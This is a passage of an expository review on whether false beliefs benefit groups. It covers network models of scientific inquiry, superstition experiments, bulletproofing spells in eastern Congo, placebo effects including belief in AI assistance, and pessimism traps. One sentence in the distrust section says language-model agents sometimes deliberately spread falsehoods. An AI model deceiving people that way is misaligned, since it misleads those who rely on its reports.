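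Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in this model where the complete network was more reliable. They object that sparse communication helps only in a small part of the range they tested, and that nobody knows whether real research communities fall within that part. They conclude that the result describes something that could happen in science but gives little reason to think it regularly does. They regard two other findings as more robust, namely that good inquiry needs transient diversity and that the shape of the network matters only for hard problems.

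Confirmation bias also helps little when the problem is easy. When option A in Gabriel and O'Connor's model succeeds 47.5% of the time instead of 49.9%, nearly every unbiased group finds the better option, so the bias has almost no room to help. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that diversity has little value in easy problems. He reports the same pattern in other models, where agents search among hundreds or thousands of options. Diversity helps in those models if many solutions are better than similar ones but not the best overall, because a group that searches in one place can get stuck on one of them.

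### Distrust of people who disagree

Agents can also resist evidence because of who reports it. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, studied agents that investigate two unrelated questions at once, each with its own options A and B. All agents see all results and report honestly, but each trusts a report less if the sender's beliefs differ from its own. The difference between two agents, d, is the straight-line distance between their beliefs on a graph with one axis per question.

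Suppose an agent thought beforehand that a result had probability p. When another agent reports the result, the first agent's confidence that it really occurred is

1 − d × m × (1 − p), or zero if this is negative,

where m is the strength of distrust. The agent then averages what it would believe if the result had occurred and what it would believe if it had not, weighted by this confidence. If the confidence equals p, the report has no effect. This happens when d × m = 1, so agents stop learning from anyone whose beliefs are further away than 1/m. In one version of the model, they ignore such reports. In another, they treat them as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

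For example, suppose m is 1 and two people put the probability that a new crop is safe at 60% and 30%. If this is the only question, they are 0.3 apart, and when one reports a result that the other thought 75% likely, the other's confidence in it is 92.5%. If they are also certain of opposite answers to a question about a vaccine, the distance between them rises to √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04, and the confidence falls to 74%. They no longer learn from each other about the crop, although they disagree about it only moderately.

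Weatherall and O'Connor found that as distrust increased, groups became less likely to agree and more likely to split into lasting camps. Agents in the same camp tended to share their beliefs on both questions, even though the questions were unrelated and the agents had no ideology or other common reason to combine those beliefs.

The average number of true beliefs also fell as distrust increased. Only agents who think B is better test it, so those who wrongly prefer A distrust the agents whose results could correct them. With strong distrust, the camps approached equal size, so almost half the agents held a false belief.

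There was a small exception in simulations that began with the group already divided over one question, where very mild distrust slightly increased the number of true beliefs about the other question. At this level every agent still had some influence on every other, so the group eventually agreed but took longer. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to the benefit that Zollman found. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) also reports that discounting neighbours' evidence slowed convergence to the truth in variants of an earlier distrust model.

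Distrust does so much harm here partly because every agent reports honestly. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that distrust can help when some agents deliberately spread falsehoods, as people and language-model agents sometimes do.

### Variety without bias

In the example of the three doctors, Carl rescues the investigation by continuing to believe, correctly, that B is better. If he had been equally stubborn in favour of A, he would never have tested B and would have contributed nothing. When a group is divided between A and B, the agents who prefer B do the testing that corrects the others' false belief in A. Differing beliefs can therefore help the group, but the false ones contribute little to this benefit. Confirmation bias is a poor way of handling evidence rather than a misbelief, and it helps when it protects a true belief from misleading results.

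A false belief can sometimes have the same effect. A doctor who wrongly thinks that B cures 90% of patients will keep prescribing it, and the results will gradually correct the exaggeration. A doctor who thinks that B cures only 30% will avoid it and may never learn that this estimate is too low. Excessive pessimism about an untested option is therefore more likely to last than excessive optimism. Once a group has settled on the better option, its members can keep underestimating the other one without harm, because they no longer use it.

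Agents with accurate beliefs could run the same experiments if someone assigned them. After Ana's bad luck, Carl reasonably thinks that B has a 44% chance of being better than A. If he prescribed B to ten more patients, he would expect to cure only about 0.12 fewer than with A. If all three doctors abandon B, they will cure one fewer patient in every ten from then on. The group therefore needs Carl to keep testing B, but he can do so without misjudging the evidence.

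Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulated agents that usually chose the option with the better average result so far, but sometimes deliberately explored by trying the other one. The cycle did better than the complete network when agents rarely explored, but worse when they explored often, because the group no longer depended on poor communication to keep both options under test. Rosenstock and colleagues re-ran this model with exploration rates of 5% and 35%, and found that the difference between the networks shrank at both rates as the problem became easier.

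Rosenstock and colleagues consider exploration a better remedy than poor communication because it lets everyone use all the available data. They also propose requiring a minimum amount of data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Gabriel and O'Connor suggest that readers try adding random exploration to their model as an exercise, but they do not report how unbiased explorers compare with biased agents.

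In *Learning from Viral Information*, Dasaratha and He (2022, revised 2026) show how the design of a system can keep rational agents from settling on a belief too early, without any of them having to be biased. Their agents arrive one after another on a social-media platform, see a sample of earlier news stories, and endorse those they think are true. If the platform strongly favours popular stories, false ones that become popular early can mislead later users, who then endorse more false stories. The platform can prevent this by showing stories mostly at random at first and favouring popular ones only after enough independent information has accumulated.

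The need for variety also depends on how the group gets its evidence. In Crosscombe and Lawry (2016), *A Model of Multi-Agent Consensus for Vague and Uncertain Beliefs*, agents occasionally receive information about the world regardless of what they believe. Pairs of agents with conflicting beliefs can also compromise if their beliefs are not too far apart. Populations that combined evidence with compromise approached the truth faster than those that relied on evidence alone. Early agreement does less harm here because it doesn't stop new evidence from arriving.

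When people choose their own experiments, someone has to forgo the option that looks better to test the one that looks worse. Zollman describes exploration as a public good, so people left to themselves may explore too little. A funding agency could pay some researchers to keep testing the worse-looking option, or a clinical trial could assign the two drugs at random. A group with no organiser may have no such means, and stubborn members could then continue an investigation that reasonable members would have abandoned.

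## Experiments and field studies with people

In a simulation, the programmer decides which agents hold a false belief and can rerun the simulation without it. Researchers who study people have to either induce the belief or find people who already hold it and estimate how they would have behaved without it.

### Superstition in a public goods game

In *When Superstition Outperforms Truth*, Hajikhameneh (2026) compared false beliefs directly with accurate ones. 448 university students played a repeated public goods game in which random shocks also raised or lowered their payoffs. The description of the shocks was ambiguous, and many players came to believe that generosity brought rewards. Players then passed their beliefs on to a new generation.

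New players who accepted the superstition cooperated more than those with accurate beliefs. They were also more willing to make a voluntary sacrifice to form a group with others who did the same, and these groups provided the most public good.

In the abstract, Hajikhameneh reports the direction of these effects but no contribution levels or effect sizes. It is also unclear whether beliefs were randomly assigned to new players. The first players formed their own beliefs, and generous students, who would have contributed more anyway, may be more likely than selfish ones to conclude that generosity pays. Random assignment would only partly solve this problem, because new players would still decide whether to believe what they heard. A safe comparison would therefore include everyone who received the superstition, whether or not they believed it.

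*God Games* (Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone, 2017) describes a forerunner of this experiment in more detail. Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, players divided their tokens between a private account and a group account, and a group could invest up to 40 tokens in total. In one version, an "artificial intelligence" then added 5 tokens to every member's earnings or took 5 away. The instructions stated truthfully that its calculations took the players' investments into account, but the two adjustments were about equally likely whatever the players did.

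Suppose, to use an invented rate of return, that each token in the group account pays half a token to every member. An investor then loses half a token on each token invested, while the group as a whole receives two. A good adjustment is worth 10 tokens more than a bad one, so a selfish player would invest if they held the superstition that each token raises the chance of a good adjustment by more than five percentage points.

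Groups that played without adjustments invested an average of 11 tokens per round, but almost nothing by the end. Groups with the artificial intelligence invested 17, and their investment hardly fell after the first few rounds. The adjustments roughly cancelled out over time, so the extra investment was a real gain. At the invented rate of return, the extra investment would have left each group 6 tokens per round better off.

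However, a third set of groups did about as well without being given any reason for superstition. These players were told that the adjustments were random, with a 50% chance of each. Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone found some superstition among them too, but it arose more readily when the source of the adjustments was uncertain. If superstition had caused the extra investment, the players with the artificial intelligence should have invested more than those who knew the adjustments were random.

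A later article, *From shocks to solidarity and superstition* (Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone, 2025), compared four descriptions of the same adjustments, ranging from uninformative to fully accurate. Under every description, contributions were about 50% higher than in the standard game. They were nearly 100% higher when each player received a separate adjustment and knew that it was random. Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone suggest that outside risk makes people show solidarity, and that people then rationalise their behaviour with superstition. If so, the superstition accompanies cooperation without causing it.

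Superstition could also distract players from cooperating. When group members could send each other text messages, investment rose in every version, but the groups with the artificial intelligence now invested the least and those with openly random adjustments invested the most. Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone found that communication encouraged players to search for magical numbers. A player who thinks the artificial intelligence responds favorably to a particular total has no reason to raise investment above it.

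The voluntary sacrifices in the 2026 experiment do not require a false belief either. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2010), in *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs*, let players form groups by giving up part of what they could earn privately. These sacrifices reduced free riding even though the players shared no doctrine or group identity. Suppose that an invested token returns half a token to its owner, and that group members agree to halve the value of every token they keep. The owner of a token then loses nothing by investing it. People who intend to keep their tokens have the most to lose by joining, so they tend to stay out. A superstition may still make people more willing to accept such a sacrifice.

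### Superstitions that benefit nobody

A superstition can also pass from person to person without benefiting the group. Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior and illusions*, asked 38 people to find out how to earn points by clicking a coloured rectangle on a screen. Whether or not anyone clicked, points arrived at irregular intervals when the rectangle was one colour and never arrived when it was another.

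Ten participants worked alone for three sessions. Their median clicking rate fell by about a third between the first session and the third. By the second session, six reported that they had no control over the points, though the other four still thought they had some.

The remaining 28 participants took part in four chains. The first person in each chain watched the experimenters' accomplice click only while points were arriving. That person then took over while the next person watched, and so on, for six or eight people. The useless clicking continued to the end of every chain. In the two chains where the colours kept their meaning, all but one of the 12 participants copied the accomplice's timing. They also reported more control over the points than people working alone did.

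Each participant in a chain had only one session of three to about six minutes, so they had less time to discover that clicking was useless. A newcomer who had just watched someone click then took their place. In Morsky and Akçay's model, newcomers sustain a false belief in a similar way, and the group benefits because the belief makes them cooperate. In the experiment, the points would have arrived without any clicking. A belief's survival over several generations is therefore weak evidence that it is useful, especially if people leave before they have time to test it.

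### Bulletproofing spells in eastern Congo

Some false beliefs persist even though the believers risk their lives on them. *Why Being Wrong can be Right*, by the economists Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra (2017), uses accounts they collected in March 2015 of spells that supposedly protect fighters from bullets. Its main case is Bulambika, a village in South Kivu in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The FDLR, a Hutu militia, regularly raided the area until 2012, and two of its attacks on neighbouring villages killed 45 people.

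In 2012, an elder dreamed that his ancestors taught him how to make young men bulletproof. He prepared a powder from plants and animal organs and gave it to a goat, and other villagers shot at the goat. It survived, which convinced them that the powder worked. When the militia next came, young men who would previously have fled went through a ritual and fought, at first only with machetes. They captured firearms from the militia, and the spell spread to other villages, whose fighters belonged to the Raia Mutomboki defence movement. By March 2015, the area had been at peace for two years.

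Some of the defenders died of gunshot wounds, but their deaths did not discredit the spell, because survivors assumed that the dead had broken the conditions for its protection. Common conditions for such spells include not drinking rainwater and not eating cucumbers, and a fighter's companions can rarely be sure that he followed them.

Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra explain the benefit with a model of two defenders who choose efforts e₁ and e₂, each between 0 and 1. Security is worth √(e₁e₂) to each of them, so each one's effort is more useful if the other also fights. The first defender's true cost is e₁²/2, but he perceives it as γe₁²/2, so he underestimates it when γ is below 1. If both defenders have the same γ, each chooses an effort of 1/(2γ), up to the maximum of 1.

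The next table shows the efforts and material payoffs. The payoffs in the first and third rows come from the original paper, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Who underestimates the cost | Effort of first and second defender | Material payoff of first and second defender |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| Both, by 25% | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.444 and 0.444 |
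| Both, by 50% | 1 and 1 | 0.500 and 0.500 |
| Only the first, by 50% | 0.84 and 0.59 | 0.354 and 0.530 |

When both defenders underestimate the cost by half, they make the efforts that are best for them jointly. Two defenders who knew the true cost could not sustain these efforts without a way to enforce them, because each would earn more by reducing his effort to about 0.63 while the other stayed at 1. In the last row, only one defender underestimates the cost. He earns less than he would if both knew the true cost, while the other defender earns more than anyone else in the table.

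The error must also be moderate. If effort had no upper limit, two defenders who underestimated the cost by 75% would each choose an effort of 2, and the cost would use up the entire benefit.

Since sceptics do better than believers within a village, the belief needs some other advantage to persist. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra argue that villages with the belief are more likely to survive attacks, and that other villages may copy them. They think this kind of selection is strong in eastern Congo because villages are small, few people move between them, and conflict is frequent.

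Many spells also forbid fighters to steal from civilians or rape them, which gives believers a reason to treat civilians better. This benefit was less stable, because some militias relaxed these rules as they lost their ties to the population and became more mercenary.

### The dead and the missing comparison

In the model, fighting harms both defenders equally, and both end up better off overall. In a real battle, most fighters may survive unharmed while a few die and never enjoy the peace. A villager might reasonably accept that risk in advance if the alternative is further massacres, but the spell gives him a false idea of the risk.

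Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra acknowledge that the belief harms some individuals, but they do not report how many defenders died. Without that number, nobody can weigh the deaths in battle against those that the resistance prevented.

The case study shows that people can maintain such a belief despite contrary evidence, and that a village whose fighters held it drove out a militia. It doesn't show that the village would have failed without the belief. The defenders also captured guns and had allies in other villages. The ritual brought the young men together and let each see who else had volunteered, which could have encouraged them even if they had doubted the powder. A village that required its young men to serve, or paid them, might also have raised enough fighters.

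Choosing a village that won makes the belief look more effective than it may be. A fair test would include villages whose supposedly bulletproof fighters lost, as well as threatened villages without the spell. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra found that 46 of 53 active armed groups used some kind of magic, but they do not compare the success of these groups with that of the seven that used none. Those seven all had Rwandan origins or sympathies, so they also differed from the rest in other ways. If both sides in a conflict believe they are protected, both may fight harder, causing more deaths without making either side safer.

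It is also uncertain how firmly the fighters believed in the spell. The NOMIS Foundation's *A motley of attitudes* (2026) reports that Ryan McKay, who co-wrote *The Evolution of Misbelief*, and his colleagues have since argued that people may approach magical practices with a shifting mixture of conviction, doubt and imagination. A book chapter, *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022), also notes that people can hold a false belief in a way that has little effect on what they do. The men of Bulambika attacked machine guns with machetes, but they had also seen the militia kill their friends and relatives. They might have fought even with only a faint hope that the spell worked.

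Evidence from larger populations points in the opposite direction. Lowes, Le Rossignol and Nunn note in *Traditional Supernatural Beliefs and Prosocial Behavior* that other researchers have found witchcraft and similar beliefs to be associated with less prosocial behaviour, at least at that level. This doesn't establish a cause either, since people who have little reason to trust their neighbours may be quicker to suspect them of witchcraft.

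### Gods who watch and punish

Fear of a god's punishment could discourage selfish behaviour even when no other person would find out. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this idea with data from 15 places, including communities in Fiji, Tanzania, India and Brazil. About 1,000 people took part in each of the study's games.

In one game, a participant had 30 coins, two cups and a die with two equally likely outcomes. One cup was for the participant and the other was for an unknown member of the same religion who lived far away. Before each roll, the participant silently chose a cup. The roll then determined whether the coin should go into that cup or the other one. Participants could cheat without anyone knowing, but if everyone was honest, about half of all the coins would go to the distant strangers. In another game, participants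 divided 10 coins as they liked. Both games also had a version in which the recipients were a local believer and a distant one.

Bendixen and colleagues asked participants to list what angered an important local god, and calculated what share of each list concerned the treatment of other people. This share did not reliably predict how many coins participants gave to a distant believer.

A god's perceived power to watch and punish seems to matter somewhat more. Bendixen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same 15 places by Lang and others, who found that people who rated their god as more watchful and punitive allocated coins less selfishly. The association was small but robust. This doesn't show that the belief causes the behaviour, because fair-minded people may be more inclined to imagine a strict god. A study of the Ik in Uganda provides more direct evidence. Participants whom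 the researchers reminded of supernatural punishment gave more to a needy stranger from their community. But a study across several communities found no clear association between belief in supernatural punishment and charitable giving.

These results provide little evidence about whether false beliefs benefit groups. Nobody can show that these gods do not exist, so belief in them does not meet the definition of a misbelief. The coin games also measure fairness rather than group welfare, because the number of coins is fixed and players only decide who gets them.

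### When a manager's error does no harm

Castillo and Youn (2023), in *When Biased Beliefs Lead to Optimal Action*, used chance to create false beliefs, which let them measure the effect of the error itself. Each participant acted as a manager who divided 100 projects between two team members without knowing how productive each was. After each of 50 rounds, the manager saw the team's total output, slightly distorted by random noise, but never each member's contribution.

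In one version, the manager divided the projects between the two team members. If their productivities are a₁ and a₂, and the first receives x projects, expected output is

a₁√x + a₂√(100 − x).

In the other version, the manager divided the projects between the pair and a robot with a known productivity of 50. If the pair receives x projects, expected output is

((a₁ + a₂)/2)√x + 50√(100 − x).

Suppose the true productivities are 10 and 90, but the manager thinks both are 50. The manager gives each of the two members 50 projects and expects an output of about 707. The actual output is also about 707, because one member falls short of the manager's expectation by as much as the other exceeds it, so the manager has no reason to suspect an error. Giving almost all the work to the better member would have produced about 906. Like the overproducing firm in He and Libgober's model, the manager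 holds a false belief that fits the average result.

When the same manager divides the work between the pair and the robot, the false beliefs do no harm, because the optimal division depends only on the pair's average productivity, which the manager correctly believes is 50.

Castillo and Youn tested the prediction in two experiments. In the first, one of the two team members was the manager, so the errors included people's natural tendency to overrate themselves. In the second, managers judged two other people and received a hint about whether one of them was below average. The hint had a 75% chance of being correct, so it misled managers at random.

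| Average loss of output in the last ten rounds | Work divided between the two members | Work divided between the pair and the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' own errors | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Errors induced by random hints | 6.9 | 3.9 |

The misleading hints were unrelated to the managers' abilities or personalities, so the second row supports a causal conclusion, but only about how much harm an error does. A manager who knew the true productivities could always choose the best division, so no error could improve on the truth. To exclude strategic behaviour, Castillo and Youn had the team members complete the tasks that determined their productivity in advance, so they could not respond to the manager or to each other. The experiment therefore cannot test benefits that depend on how others react, such as when one partner's overconfidence encourages another to work harder.

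### What a stronger experiment would need

To show that a false belief benefits a group of people, an experiment would have to vary the belief, measure what the whole group gains, and record what each member gains or loses.

| Study | What the researchers assigned | What they measured | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajikhameneh | Random shocks with an ambiguous description | Cooperation and provision of the public good | Players who contribute more than others |
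| Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone | Random shocks and how the instructions described them | Investment in the public good | Players who invest more than others |
| Benvenuti and colleagues | Whether people worked alone or watched someone first | Clicking and sense of control | Nobody, apart from wasted effort |
| Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra | Nothing | Villagers' accounts | Defenders who died |
| Bendixen and colleagues | Nothing | Division of a fixed number of coins | Whoever receives fewer coins |
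| Castillo and Youn | Hints that misled some managers by chance | Output of the team | Managers with false beliefs |

Researchers could add Castillo and Youn's random hints to the public goods game. In some groups, the adjustments to earnings would depend on how much members invested, and in others they would be random. Every group would get a hint about which kind of adjustment it had and be told truthfully that one hint in four was wrong. Chance would decide which of the groups with random adjustments got a wrong hint, so researchers could compare the total earnings of misled and correctly informed groups without lying to anyone.

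Giving the false hint to only one or two members of some groups would show whether those members do worse than their better-informed companions, as the lone believer does in the model of village defence. Other groups could know for certain that the adjustments were random and be allowed to make a joint sacrifice. If these groups earned as much as the misled ones, the false belief would have no advantage over the truth combined with a suitable rule.

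## The placebo and nocebo analogies

A placebo effect is an improvement caused by expecting a treatment to help, and a nocebo effect is a worsening caused by expecting harm. Both seem to show that a false belief can have real consequences, since a patient may feel better after taking a pill that contains no drug. The comparison between placebos and useful group misbeliefs is only partly sound, because a placebo acts on the believer, while the gains in Morsky and Akçay's model come largely from what other people do.

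### Measuring the effect of expectation

Suppose doctors give a sugar pill to 100 people with back pain, and 50 of them feel better a month later. Some would have recovered anyway. People also tend to seek treatment when their pain is at its worst, so on average they feel better later whatever they take. To separate these changes from the placebo effect, the doctors need a no-treatment arm, a randomly chosen group that gets no pill. If 35 of 100 people in that arm improve, the pill accounts for only 15 of the 50 improvements.

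An ordinary drug trial compares a drug with a placebo, which shows how much the drug adds but not how many people on the placebo would have improved anyway. A no-treatment group helps measure this, but its members know they are getting nothing and may report less improvement out of disappointment. Tests of performance partly avoid this problem because researchers can count correct answers instead of relying on self-reports.

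*Evidence for Cognitive Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Healthy Individuals* (Turi, Bjørkedal and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on 80 people in five groups of 16. Participants had to learn which of two Chinese symbols paid out more often. On the first day, the placebo and nocebo groups received sham electrical brain stimulation, which made the skin tingle but did not affect the brain. The experimenters told the placebo group that the stimulation would improve their performance and the nocebo group that it would impair it. They also secretly made the task easier for the placebo group and harder for the nocebo group, so that experience seemed to confirm what they had said.

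On the second day, both groups received the sham stimulation again, and everyone did the ordinary version of the task. Two control groups had the same easier or harder practice without any stimulation. A "natural history" group did only the ordinary task on both days. The table compares each group's change in accuracy between the two days with the natural history group's change, in log odds of a correct choice.

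| Group | Practice on the first day | Stimulation and suggestion | Extra improvement over the natural history group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Easier task | "It will help" | 0.55 |
| Placebo control | Easier task | None | 0.24 |
| Nocebo control | Harder task | None | 0.32 |
| Nocebo | Harder task | "It will impair" | −0.07 |

The nocebo group improved about as much as the natural history group, so comparing only those two would have shown no nocebo effect. But the nocebo group had practised more, and the control group with the same extra practice improved by 0.39 more than the nocebo group. Comparing the placebo group with only the natural history group would also have overstated the placebo effect, since the placebo group improved by 0.55 more than the natural history group but only 0.31 more than its own control group.

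Turi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in effort could also explain their results, because they told the placebo group that the second day's task would be harder and the nocebo group that it would be easier. They offered everyone a bonus for good performance to reduce this problem.

In a 2026 online experiment, people aged 65 to 80 listened to a tone for four minutes. One group read that the tone would improve their attention, another that it would impair their attention, and a third that it had no effect. Before and after listening, all participants had to spot an occasional odd sound or circle among identical ones, and the task became harder as they did better.

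With sounds, the placebo and control groups improved after listening to the tone, while the nocebo group did not. With circles, the nocebo group got worse and the other two stayed about the same. The positive description led more people to expect an improvement, but the placebo group performed no better than the control group.

Only about a quarter of the nocebo group said they expected to do worse, not significantly more than in the control group. The negative text seems to have done harm without clearly changing what most people consciously expected. The result is less certain because the groups had already differed before they heard the tone, so the researchers had to compare how much each group changed. The positive suggestion may have worked better in Turi and colleagues' study because participants there had apparently experienced the promised improvement, while the older adults had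 only read about it.

### Believing that an AI is helping

Researchers have found similar effects when people think an AI system is helping them. These experiments concern human beliefs about AI, not beliefs held by AI.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another. Some participants thought an AI was adapting the puzzles to them, although nobody had such help. They expected to do better, and afterwards still thought they had. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this correlation doesn't show that the expectations helped, because good puzzle-solvers have reason to expect success.

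Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, found a small effect on performance itself. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two letters it was. Each person did half the trials with a supposed AI switched on and half with it switched off. With the AI "on", they answered in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and got 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. Practice had a larger effect, making responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment, but the order of the conditions varied so that practice could not explain the result.

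Kloft and colleagues tried to create a nocebo effect by having half the participants read that the AI made people perform worse. Those participants still expected it to help, and the improvement did not depend on which description participants had read. People's existing confidence in AI outweighed the warning.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In two of three conditions, the students thought an AI was assisting the mouse. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their expected performance at about 5.6 in these conditions and 3.6 in the other, but their speed and accuracy hardly differed. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed one as small as that found by Kloft and colleagues.

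In interviews, many of the students described the supposedly assisted mouse as smoother or faster, but their formal ratings of workload and usability did not reliably improve. A belief can therefore change how people describe an experience without changing what they achieve. All these participants worked alone, so the experiments do not show whether a shared belief in an AI's help would benefit a team.

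### How a placebo effect can spread

*The Population Dynamics of the Placebo Effect* (Hong, 2021) models how people's beliefs about a treatment could reinforce one another. When more patients believe in a treatment, more of them recover, which persuades others to believe in it. During fieldwork in southwest China, Hong met people who had been sceptical of a treatment until it seemed to cure a friend or relative.

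The baseline efficacy of a treatment, E_b, is the share of cases in which it succeeds for patients who do not believe in it at all. Its realised efficacy, E_r, also includes the effect of belief:

E_r = E_b + βp + β₁E_b p.

Here p is the strength of belief, from 0 to 1, and β is the size of the placebo effect. The last term lets belief add more to treatments that already work well. Efficacy cannot exceed 1.

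A newcomer forms a belief by observing n people who have used the treatment, T of whom recovered:

p = (n wₐ + T wₒ) / (n wₐ + n wₒ).

The weight wₒ is the importance the newcomer gives to results, and wₐ is the importance given to the mere fact that people use the treatment. On average T equals nE_r, so each generation's efficacy determines the next generation's belief, which in turn determines its efficacy. This process settles at

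E* = [wₐ(E_b + β + β₁E_b) + wₒE_b] / [wₐ + wₒ(1 − β − β₁E_b)],

or at 1 if the placebo effect is strong enough. The equilibrium is unique because, below the ceiling of 1, each generation's efficacy is a straight-line function of the previous generation's.

Suppose a treatment has a baseline efficacy of 20%, β is 0.3, β₁ is zero, and people give equal weight to use and results. If the first patients are completely sceptical, 20% of them recover. The next generation's belief is 0.6, which raises efficacy to 38%. Belief then rises to 0.69 and efficacy to 41%, close to where both settle.

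| What people count as evidence | Belief at equilibrium | Realised efficacy at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Only results | 0.29 | 29% |
| Use and results equally | 0.71 | 41% |
| Only use | 1.00 | 50% |

If we interpret the belief as an estimate of how often the treatment works, it is accurate in the first row and exaggerated in the other two. Belief adds 21 percentage points in the second row. About 9 of those would remain if everyone knew the true success rate, and the other 12 or so depend on exaggeration.

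Placebo effects can also keep better treatments from spreading. Suppose a new treatment has a baseline efficacy of 40%, twice that of the old one. Nobody believes in the new treatment yet, while the old one's reputation raises its success rate to 41%. People who compare results therefore see no reason to switch, even though the new treatment's efficacy would rise to about 65% if it became as established as the old one.

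Hong simulated this competition in populations of 200, with 5% of people starting with the new treatment. Each new generation observed a few members of the previous one and was more likely to choose the treatment it believed in more. The placebo effect mainly favoured the existing treatment and made inferior new treatments less likely to spread.

There was an exception for new treatments that were moderately better than the old one. If people observed many others and gave equal weight to use and results, the placebo effect could help such a treatment spread. Once the new treatment had gained some followers, belief raised its efficacy above the old one's. (The printed formula for the probability of choosing each treatment swaps the two weights, so anyone reproducing the model should work from the definitions of belief that precede it.)

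Hong suggests that some weak treatments persist because they help people who believe in them. Such a belief benefits a community that has no alternative, but can harm it once a better treatment is available. The harm could be greater than the model implies, because every outcome in the model is either a success or a failure. A review that Hong cites found placebo effects mainly in people's reports of pain. A patient who feels better but still has a dangerous infection might count as a success and persuade others to use the treatment.

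### Hemmerich's comparison with simulated societies

Hemmerich began his study of simulated misbelief with the examples of placebos, where belief helps people, and nocebos, where it harms them. He compared the nocebo effect with the deaths at Jonestown in 1978, where Jim Jones told his followers that an attack was imminent and that mass suicide was the only way out. He contrasted this with Doran's example of people who avoid a contaminated stream because they think it is holy. He chose simulation partly because experiments with misbelief could endanger human participants.

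However, the followers of Jones died from poison, which would also have killed an unbeliever who drank it. Similarly, the people in Doran's example stay healthy because they do not drink the water, not because they expect to stay healthy. In both cases, the belief leads people to do something that, unlike taking a placebo, has the same effect whatever they expect from it.

The agents in Hemmerich's simulations have nothing like a placebo response either. Their beliefs change where they go and whom they attack, but expecting more energy from food does not give an agent more. His results, including the larger populations he found when agents could make friends, are therefore not evidence of a collective placebo effect. He does not return to placebos in his conclusions.

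### Pessimism traps

A group might suffer something like a nocebo effect if its members' pessimism made outcomes worse for all of them. The philosopher Jennifer Morton described "pessimism traps", in which people have evidence that others like them rarely achieve an ambitious goal, so they choose a more modest one. Few then achieve the ambitious goal, which discourages the next person. *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this idea.

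In the model, agents choose one after another between action A, which has a payoff of 1, and action B, which has a payoff of 0. At first they consider the two actions equally likely to be better. Each agent receives a private hint, which is correct with a fixed probability above one half, and sees what all earlier agents chose, but not their hints or payoffs. An agent whose evidence is balanced follows its own hint.

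Suppose hints are correct 60% of the time, but the first two agents both receive wrong ones and choose B. If the third agent receives a hint in favour of A, it counts two hints for B and one for A, which gives A only a 40% chance of being better, so it chooses B. The fourth agent realises that the third would have chosen B with either hint, so it learns nothing from that choice. It faces the same evidence as the third agent and also chooses B, as does everyone after it.

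Economists call this an information cascade. A community gets stuck on one action once the choices that reveal hints favour it by two. If each hint is correct 60% of the time, about 31% of communities get stuck on B and the other 69% settle on A. Watching others therefore still helps on average, since agents who relied only on their own hints would choose correctly 60% of the time. Sharing the hints would help much more, since a majority vote based on 100 hints would be right about 97% of the time.

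The agents in the trap think the truth is unlikely, but they have reasoned correctly from the evidence they have. Blum and colleagues show that a government can free them by subsidising A, if the subsidy is neither too small nor too large. In the example, a trapped agent whose hint favours A needs a subsidy of at least 0.2 to choose it, while one whose hint favours B needs about 0.54. With a subsidy between these amounts, agents follow their own hints, so their choices give later agents new information. With a larger subsidy, everyone chooses A, and later agents conclude that the others did so only for the money.

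In this example, the government must pay the subsidy for fewer than 20 rounds on average, after which the community keeps choosing A without it. If the hints are barely better than chance, at 51%, the upper limit rises to 200 rounds. The paper also covers the case of several communities where the best action differs from one to another and the government doesn't know which is best in each. The government can then vary the subsidy at random, because a subsidy of the wrong size leaves a trapped community no worse off, while one of the right size produces new information.

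Pessimism in this model differs from a nocebo effect because it does not make A less rewarding. The first trapped agent to try A would receive the full payoff of 1, so the harm comes entirely from not trying it. Under-trust is closer to a nocebo effect, because people who underestimate others' cooperation stop cooperating themselves, which reduces what the remaining cooperators gain.

The pessimism Morton describes may also be accurate. If employers discriminate against a group, its members may be right to think an ambitious career is unlikely to succeed. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their model also omits the risk of pursuing ambitious goals and the years of investment required before they bring any benefit.

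### What the believer's own response contributes

A placebo can relieve the pain of someone who lives alone, but in a public goods game, an optimist who contributes because of a false belief gets little or nothing back if their neighbours contribute nothing. Because the belief's benefit to a cooperative community depends on how other people act, it can't be found by adding up the belief's effects on isolated individuals.

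In Hong's model, patients influence each other by providing evidence that a treatment works, but each patient's recovery depends only on the treatment and that patient's own belief. This model is the closest of these to a collective placebo effect. Doran's agents can benefit from a false belief without a physical response or a group, since a lone agent that avoids the fatal zone also lives longer.

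A patient who takes a placebo may believe that the pill contains a drug and that it will bring relief. The first belief stays false, but the second can come true because the patient holds it, as the depositors' belief does in Merton's example of a bank run. Newcomers' optimism can also come true in the coordination dilemma, but not in the cooperation dilemma.

### When people learn the truth

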